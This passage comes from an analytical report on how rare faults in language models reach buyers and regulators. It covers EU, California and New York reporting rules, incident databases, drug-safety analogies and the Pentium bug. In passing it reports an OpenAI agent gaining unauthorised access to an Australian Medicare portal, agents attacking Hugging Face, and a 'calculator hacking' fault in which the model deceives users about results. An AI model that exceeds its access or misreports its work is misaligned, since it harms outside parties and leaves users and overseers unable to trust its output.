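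Confidentiality is another obstacle. The insurer's example may contain a claimant's name and medical details, and removing them may also remove whatever triggered the fault. If the insurer has zero data retention, the developer can't look up the conversation.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reviewed what developers do with such reports. Developers generally gave users an email address, a form or an online forum for feedback, but the review found few incentives to use these channels and little information about what developers did in response. Developers didn't typically publish summaries of the feedback, and there was little evidence that they shared what they learned from monitoring. Companies that build products on a model also hold useful evidence, but privacy rules and worries about competitors may stop them from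 sharing it.

OpenAI has since published the failure rates for GPT-5.4, but that was its own decision. A buyer that reports a fault still cannot be sure that other buyers will hear about it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, which include many products used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Amendments to the act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models.

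The table compares the reporting duties described in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and a summary of New York's law by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports | 2 August 2025 |
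| EU code of practice (a voluntary way to comply with Article 55) | Serious incident | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Same as Article 55 | No duty to publish reports | For companies that sign it |
| EU, Article 72 (high-risk systems) | None; monitoring is continuous | None | The provider's own records | No duty to publish results | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish reports | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
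| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislature, from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislative leaders, from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

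Under the code of practice, a developer must also send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying rules. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

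The July amendments postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements, but not Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since August 2026. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* nevertheless gives the postponed dates for incident reporting too. This makes sense, because a duty to report on high-risk systems has little effect until the rules defining them apply. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their providers significantly change the design.

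### Whether an ordinary error counts

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An error such as a model approving $95 an hour for labour instead of $80 does not meet this definition.

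California sets a still higher bar. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. SB 53 defines such a risk in nearly the same way as the Illinois law, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
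- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and its list of critical safety incidents is very similar.

Of the faults described so far, calculator hacking may look closest to the last item on California's list because it is a form of deception, but the model deceives its user, not its developer, and the result is a sum of uncertain origin. In the EU, unsafe help with self-harm could count as a serious incident if it contributed to a death, even if it happened only once. None of these laws sets a failure rate above which a developer must report. A fault in 5% of responses that cost each buyer a few dollars would probably never qualify.

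It can also be hard to decide whether harm is serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that this threshold is hard to apply uniformly, and identifies this as a central problem with the EU's system. For example, the definition doesn't make clear whether thousands of small overpayments could together count as serious harm to property.

Article 72 comes closest to covering ordinary errors. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. A provider could discover a rare fault this way, but it doesn't have to publish what it finds. The article may not cover the insurer's work at all, because the EU's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for life and health insurance, but not checking repair invoices for cars.

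The provider may also be a different company from the model's developer. If the insurer built its own high-risk tool on GPT-5.4 and used it under its own name, the insurer would probably be the provider. It would then have to monitor the tool and report incidents to a regulator, but OpenAI might not hear about them.

### Who sees the reports

Incident-reporting laws mainly inform governments. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early-warning system for the authorities that supervise the market. Those authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to warn other buyers.

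In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the copies sent to the governor and legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. New York also exempts its incident reports from public disclosure. A buyer might learn from a yearly summary without names that three models had caused injuries, but not whether it uses one of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

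Buyers in the EU may still benefit without seeing a report. If an authority decides that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the system. The provider must then correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. A provider that discovers a breach itself must also inform the organisations using the system, where applicable. In either case the second insurer would get a fix or a warning, but only if the system was high-risk and the fault breached the rules.

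Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in California and New York. Offices in both states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, a company in the EU that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission only if it believes the model's developer has broken its obligations under the AI Act. An occasional wrong answer isn't a breach in itself, so most rare faults would give the company no grounds for complaint.

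### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a developer can take to notify those affected, even when it knows who they are and what happened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating the agent internally, so Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, was affected as an outside party, not as a buyer.

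Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, which puts the access on 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
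| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies have been told | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The email was sent 83 days after the incident, and the first 54 of those days passed before OpenAI is known to have documented what had happened. A legal deadline that runs from discovery wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay, but closer monitoring at the time might have.

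The other 29 days passed after OpenAI had documented the incident. OpenAI then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, later said such reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met these requirements.

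At an Australian inquiry on breaches, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The government plans to introduce an AI safety bill.

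If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August. But the incident probably wouldn't have met California's definition, because nobody appears to have been hurt. Even if it had, the report would have gone to a California state office instead of the Australian agency.

The case is only indirect evidence about buyers. OpenAI may well contact paying customers faster, since it has account managers and contracts with them. But a single break-in is easier to notify people about than a rare fault in ordinary answers, because the affected party is obvious. If a model occasionally misreads repair estimates, the developer may not know which customers use it for that.

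### Databases built from news reports

Public databases don't depend on a legal duty to report. The AI Incident Database, which Partnership on AI helped to found, accepts submissions from anyone. Volunteers and editors review the submissions and group news articles and other accounts of the same event under one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify relevant news articles. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could.

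The OECD's incident monitor can pick up warnings from companies that sell security products. Its entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* covers a warning from one such company, Rubrik, that businesses were adopting AI agents faster than they could control them. The monitor classed this as a hazard, although no harm had occurred, according to its AI-generated explanation. The OECD cautions that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

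This entry would be of little use to an insurer looking for faults in its model. News reports are better suited to dramatic failures than to frequent ones, so the fault the insurer wants to know about, such as a wrong labour rate on a garage's invoice, is unlikely to appear in them.

The number of cases in a database also can't give a failure rate. If N is the number of interactions with a model, θ its failure rate and s the share of failures that reach the database, then:

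expected number of cases = N × θ × s

Comparing models by their number of reported cases can mislead, because some models are used far more than others. Suppose a database lists ten cases for model A and two for model B, and people had 5 billion interactions with A and 100 million with B. A has five times as many reported cases, but B has ten times as many per interaction (20 per billion, compared with 2 for A). Even this second comparison is fair only if the same share of failures reached the database for both models, and journalists probably pay more attention to a famous company's mistakes. A rising number of cases could likewise mean that models have become worse, that more people use them, or that newspapers have become more interested.

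The count also depends on what editors treat as one incident. If a model gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers and a newspaper covers it once, the database may record one case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents, discusses this difficulty, and concludes that some uncertainty in incident records is unavoidable.

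Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases two databases miss from their overlap. If one has 200 cases, another has 150 and they share 60, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60, or 500. This method assumes that being in one database doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. Two databases that both rely on newspapers will tend to hold the same famous cases, so the true total would be higher than the estimate. Errors that never reach the news wouldn't affect the overlap, because neither database would include them.

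Pratt and Tanjaya found that databases of user reports existed, but the infrastructure for coordinated reporting was limited. They contrast this with software security, where developers have uniform ways to receive reports of a vulnerability. Software security also has a public catalogue, CVE, that gives each vulnerability its own number.

### A shared system for flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues propose something similar for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They use the word "flaw" broadly, so a report needn't wait until somebody has suffered harm. They recommend three changes:

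- A standard form and rules for researchers would make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and rank by urgency.
- Developers would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would send each report to everyone it may concern, including other developers, because the same flaw can affect several models.

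The last change would address the main weakness of today's laws, that reports go only to a regulator. A shared system could send the insurer's report to other insurers as well as to OpenAI. It could also help the public learn about faults that a developer has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Rare faults would be harder to handle than most software bugs, because a model may respond correctly when someone repeats the prompt. If a prompt triggers the fault 1% of the time, a developer would need to run it about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A developer that ran it ten times would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, and might close the report. The insurer could prevent this by stating how many times it ran the prompt and how often the model failed.

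Flaw reports could produce a failure rate if every buyer, including those that found no cases, also stated how many interactions it had checked. If a fault occurs 3.7 times in 100,000 interactions, about 17 of 100 buyers the insurer's size would see at least one case in a month. If only those 17 reported, they would have about 18.5 cases in 85,000 interactions, or 22 per 100,000, which is six times the true rate. Few people bother to report that nothing happened, so a shared system would probably need automatic monthly reports from every buyer.

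A system that accepts reports from anyone would also receive many false alarms, and somebody would have to pay for people to check them.

### How drug regulators do it

Medicine has run a similar system for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to regulators or drug companies, and the companies must pass on what they receive. In the EU, a company has 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect and 90 days to report a non-serious one. The AI laws have no such rule for non-serious errors, the kind most buyers are likely to encounter.

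Drug regulators usually don't know how many people have taken a drug when they examine these reports. They therefore compare the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for others. If a of a drug's n reports describe a particular side effect, and c of the m reports for all other drugs do, the proportional reporting ratio is:

PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

The same calculation would work for AI. Suppose a shared database holds 1,000 reports about model A, 40 of them describing invented policy numbers, and 9,000 about other models, 90 of them describing the same problem. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4. Under a common rule that Evans, Waller and Davis published in 2001, a side effect deserves investigation if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests the result isn't due to chance. The example easily meets all three conditions.

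The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people use each model. If model A had ten times as many users, and so ten times as many reports of every kind, the ratio would still be 4. But it doesn't measure how often model A invents policy numbers, and reports of an unrelated fault can lower it. If users sent another 3,000 reports about model A being slow, invented policy numbers would fall to 1% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 1. Publicity about a fault can raise the ratio by encouraging people to report that fault more than others.

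*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported. If buyers likewise reported only 6% of calculator-hacking cases, the insurer would send one report every nine or ten months. A hundred buyers like it would send about ten a month, which might be enough for someone to notice a pattern.

That may be optimistic for AI. Calculator hacking may leave no visible sign, whereas a patient with a rash knows that something is wrong even if the cause is unclear. A drug's composition also stays the same for years, but OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.1 traffic covers only four weeks before GPT-5.2 replaced it, so a hundred buyers would have filed about ten reports on each such version.

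Drug regulators publish far more than AI regulators will have to. The US Food and Drug Administration lets anyone search its database of reports, warns that the reports can't be used to calculate how common a side effect is, and lists possible new risks every quarter. The European Medicines Agency publishes its recommendations on the possible risks it has assessed. When the evidence is strong enough, a warning goes into the leaflet that comes with the drug, where doctors and patients who never filed a report can read it.

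European leaflets also give frequencies where the evidence allows. A side effect is "rare" if it affects between 1 and 10 people in 10,000, and "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the same scale applied to responses, calculator hacking would be rare in consumer ChatGPT and unsafe help with self-harm would be very rare.

Researchers estimate those frequencies from clinical trials and large collections of health records, which show how many people took a drug without any problem. Such records often come from hospitals and insurers, so outside researchers can study a drug without relying on its maker. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is usage telemetry, which is held by the developer.

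## Does reputation gather what many buyers know separately?

Buyers can learn from one another without a form or a regulator. The insurer's claims manager can complain to a friend at another insurer, or read a programmer's complaint on an online forum. If enough buyers talk, a model that fails too often should get a bad reputation and its developer should lose customers, even though no single buyer could have measured the failure rate.

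Public complaints can be informative even if buyers mention only a few of their failures. The two models discussed earlier fail 5 and 35 times in 100,000 responses. A hundred insurers with 5,000 interactions a month each would together have an average of 25 failures a month with the first model or 175 with the second. If they mention 1% of these in public, anyone can read an average of 0.25 complaints a month about the first model or 1.75 about the second. One insurer would have the same average number of failures in its own work, so public complaints from a hundred buyers would be about as informative as the records of one buyer that recognises every failure.

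### How reputation rewards quality

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a company whose product has either high or low quality. Buyers can't see which, so they pay according to the company's reputation, which is the probability they assign to high quality. The company can invest in quality at any time. Its quality stays the same until a shock, such as a new technology, makes it obsolete. The new quality depends on whether the company was investing when the shock came.

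The company's incentive to invest depends on what kind of news reaches buyers. Suppose the only news is of public breakdowns, which happen at a rate μ if quality is low and never if it is high. One breakdown reduces the company's reputation to zero. If V(x) is the value of a company with reputation x, high quality saves it an expected loss of roughly:

μ × [V(x) − V(0)]

Now suppose the only news is of breakthroughs, which only a high-quality product can achieve and which raise the company's reputation to 1. High quality then brings an expected gain of roughly:

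μ × [V(1) − V(x)]

The table applies these formulas to two invented developers. News arrives once every ten years on average, a ruined developer is worth nothing, and one with a perfect reputation is worth $1 billion.

| Yearly value of having high quality | Well-regarded developer, worth $900 million | Poorly regarded developer, worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad news arrives | $90 million | $10 million |
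| Only good news arrives | $10 million | $90 million |

News about rare failures is nearly all bad, because people don't post about the invoices a model read correctly. Reputation should therefore do most to motivate developers that already have a good name to protect. A developer with a poor name may give up on quality, since buyers wouldn't notice an improvement for a long time. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point to research on eBay that fits this pattern. Sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site.

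Good models fail too, though, so a single failure doesn't prove low quality. If buyers think the two models in the earlier example are equally likely, one complaint in a month should lower their confidence that they have the better one from 50% to 39%. If they were already 99% sure, it should fall only to 98.4%. A complaint therefore does little harm to a developer that buyers trust almost completely. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when news is imperfect in this way and quality is cheap enough, one possible outcome is that companies invest until their reputation is high and then let quality slip.

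The model also assumes that buyers share what they experience, for example through consumer reports. In practice, a buyer has to recognise the failure, trace it to the product and be willing to talk about it. The product must also stay the same long enough for the news to be useful, and other buyers must be able to buy from someone else. A famous fault in a computer chip met most of these conditions.

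### The Pentium division fault

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), the company's own tests in May 1994 showed that the chip rarely, but sometimes, gave slightly wrong answers when dividing two numbers. The Pentium used a table of 2,048 entries to pick each digit of an answer, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Intel considered the fault trivial and quietly corrected later chips.

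Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using a Pentium to study prime numbers. In an email of 30 October, reprinted in PVS-Studio's *Bug Inside* (2016), he explained that he had found wrong results in June but needed until 19 October to rule out his program, his other software and the rest of the computer. Intel's support staff told him that nobody had reported such a fault before.

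Nicely's email included a test that anyone could try on the Windows calculator. Dividing 1 by 824,633,702,441 and then multiplying by the same number should give 1, but a Pentium gave 0.999999996. A software executive posted the email to an online forum on 1 November, and about ten people confirmed the fault within a day.

Intel told the press that even an engineer would be unlikely to see the error, and estimated that an average spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. It offered replacement chips only to customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December, IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentium chips and published its own estimate.

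| | Chance of an error in one division | Divisions a day | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1 in 9 billion | 1,000 | 27,000 years |
| IBM | 1 in 100 million | 4.2 million | 24 days |

Intel had assumed that users divide random numbers. IBM Research (1994) pointed out that ordinary arithmetic produces the risky numbers much more often than random selection would. For example, dividing by exactly 3 was safe, but dividing by a number just below 3 could trigger the fault, and a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets a number very slightly different from 3. IBM also assumed that a spreadsheet recalculates thousands of cells a second for 15 minutes a day.

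Neither company was neutral, since Intel sold the Pentium and IBM made a competing processor. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, found that each company's estimate could be right for some users. In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, he put the error rate between one in 40 billion and one in a few thousand, depending on the work. The average rate was as little use to a Pentium owner as a developer's average is to the insurer.

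On 19 December, 50 days after Nicely's email, Intel agreed to replace the chip for any owner who asked, at a cost of $475 million. In this case, concern for its reputation also forced Intel to start publishing the Pentium's list of known faults, which industry journalists had wanted for more than five years.

Yet Nicely appears to have been the only person who noticed the fault in actual use. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly agrees with Intel that the flaw hardly mattered, and describes the recall as a huge expense for little benefit. Nicely's discovery spread because any owner could check it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) printed a test sum for its readers, and Gwennap noted in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report* that simple arithmetic in a common spreadsheet could reproduce the error. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, thought this was why the outcry was so great.

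An earlier Intel fault supports his view. Some early 386 processors made multiplication errors, but only at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and speed. Intel sold the faulty chips with a label restricting them to older software. The fault made embarrassing headlines, but people soon forgot it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two cases differ in other ways, including how many people owned a computer.

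### Faults that come and go

Many faults in language models are intermittent, which makes them more like the 386's fault than the Pentium's. As with flaw reports, a forum reader who tries a reported prompt once may well get a correct answer and conclude that the person who reported the fault did something wrong. Some prompts fail almost every time, and those can spread as quickly as Nicely's sum did, but they aren't necessarily the failures that cost businesses the most.

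Finding the source of the fault is harder too. Nicely could run the same calculation on an older computer and get the right answer. When the insurer's system sends out a wrong figure, the cause could be the model, the prompt template, the software that reads the claim form, or the cloud provider's servers. Replaying the same prompt may give a correct answer, which doesn't rule out any of these causes. A small buyer is likely to rewrite its template and move on, so other buyers never hear about the problem.

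Buyers that trace a failure to the model may still prefer not to discuss it. Programmers routinely discuss their tools in public, but an insurer that described its model's mistakes would be admitting to customers that it had sent them wrong letters. Competitors are more willing to publicise failures. AMD, which made rival chips, advertised that its customers didn't have to double-check their maths.

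A Pentium also stayed the same for as long as its owner kept it, so evidence from November was still useful in December, whereas evidence about a language model can be out of date within weeks. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when quality becomes obsolete quickly, a company's reputation depends less on its record and more on what buyers believe it is doing now. A developer's reputation, good or bad, can therefore persist after the model that earned it has been replaced.

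Finally, buyers have to be able to leave. IBM could, because it had another processor to sell. The insurer could move to another developer's model, but it would have to adapt its templates and test them again. If that work costs $6,000 and the better of the two models in the earlier example saves $300 a month, the move takes 20 months to pay for itself. By then both developers will probably have replaced their models. The insurer knows even less about the other model's rare faults than about its current model's.

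### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code illustrate these conditions in a product whose users talk a great deal. At different times, Anthropic undid the three changes described earlier.

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Days in place | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
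| Limits on the length of responses | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

Anthropic began to investigate reports in early March and published its full account on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. In the meantime, it publicly defended part of what users were complaining about. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had posted an analysis of her logs showing that Claude now read less of the existing code before changing it. TechRadar reported that the faults she counted, such as asking for unnecessary permission, rose from zero in early March to around ten a day.

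Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for her care but argued that she had probably misread part of the data. The model was still reasoning, he said, but Anthropic had stopped showing that reasoning to users, so it was missing from the logs she was studying. He described the lower effort setting as the best balance for most users and said a message in the product had announced it. One user replied that he had lost perhaps a day's work because he learned of the change only after his results got much worse.

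Much of the criticism proved justified. Anthropic later called the lower default the wrong trade-off. It believes the bug also caused a separate complaint, that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because each request had to reprocess text that the system would normally have stored. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Microsoft research manager who had found Claude sloppy even at maximum effort, which the bug might explain but the lower default can't.

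Many users also suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude because it was short of computing power, but this remains unproven. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose, though it admits that demand had stretched its systems. In an internal memo that reached the press, OpenAI's revenue chief claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. Like IBM in 1994, OpenAI stood to gain if customers believed its claim.

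Users also had trouble knowing what to blame. Willison pointed out that the problems were in the harness, the software that surrounds the model and decides what it receives, and not in the models themselves. An insurer that used Claude through the API was unaffected, but could easily have read the complaints and concluded that its own model had got worse, because both products share the name "Claude" and therefore a reputation.

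Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because it affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. Their reports helped reveal the problems in Claude Code, roughly as Nicely's sum had helped reveal the flaw in the Pentium.

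It is less clear how much the episode cost Anthropic. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. But Anthropic had announced in early April that its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. When a company is growing this fast, new customers can easily outnumber those who leave, so outsiders can't tell how many left.

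Most users kept Claude's lower default effort setting even after Anthropic added several reminders that they could raise it. This suggests that most users don't act on this kind of news, even when they only have to change a setting, which is far easier than changing suppliers. Still, those who complained helped the rest, because Anthropic restored the higher setting for everyone. Dissatisfied buyers can improve a product without leaving it, as long as the developer listens.

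### What repeated public tests can detect

An outside group could test a model every day and publish the scores, so buyers wouldn't have to interpret complaints. Suppose the group gives a coding model 50 tasks a day, and the model normally completes 70% of them. By the formula for comparing two versions, the group would need about 90 tasks before a change and another 90 after it to detect a fall to 50%, so it would detect the fall within two days of the change.

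Smaller declines take much longer to detect. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests on the instruction limiting response length, one test showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 70% to 67%, the outside group would need about 3,800 tasks on each version to detect it, which would take about 75 days. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Using the same tasks every day would make the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to detect the drop in that time.

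A public test also has to use the product the way buyers do. In spring 2026, tests that called the API directly would have found nothing wrong. Tests that ran Claude Code could have detected the lower effort setting, but would have missed the bug unless they paused for an hour mid-task.

A test of this size is far too small to be useful for rare faults. Fifty tasks a day come to about 18,000 a year. Among those, a fault as common as calculator hacking would appear about six times, if the tasks could trigger it at all.

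Tests can be more useful for comparing suppliers. Nolan cites figures from Veracode, a company that checks software for security flaws. Code from Claude Opus 4.7 contained a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, 50% for Sonnet 4.5 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. Because the older Claude models did almost as badly, the figures are better evidence of a lasting difference between the two developers than of a recent decline in Claude Code, as Nolan suggests they are. A buyer could also measure a fault this common for itself with a few hundred tasks.

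### Invented citations in court

Lawyers sometimes cite court cases that a language model invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. Two of the conditions for reputation are that people can detect an error and that someone discloses it, and invented cases meet both unusually well. The opposing lawyer and the judge can look up a citation and see that the case doesn't exist, and both have reason to mention it. The court then puts the mistake on the public record, even if the lawyer who made it doesn't want to discuss it.

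The database is therefore good evidence that models still invent citations and that courts punish lawyers who file them, but it says little about any particular model, because a court may not know which one the lawyer used. The number of cases also depends on how carefully lawyers check their drafts, as well as on how often models err. Suppose models put an invented citation into 10,000 draft filings a year. If lawyers catch 95% of these and courts write about a quarter of the rest, the database gains 125 cases. If lawyers start to catch 98%, it gains only 50, even though the models haven't improved.

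Lawyers fined for citing nonexistent cases make good news stories, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. An insurer choosing a model may therefore worry about invented citations, which it can check, and overlook wrong labour rates on garage invoices, which get no such publicity.

Publicity can also make a good model look bad. When the hundred insurers mention 1% of failures, the model that fails 5 times in 100,000 receives 0.25 complaints a month. If a scandal makes them seven times as likely to mention a failure, the same model receives 1.75 complaints a month, as many as the worse model did before the scandal.
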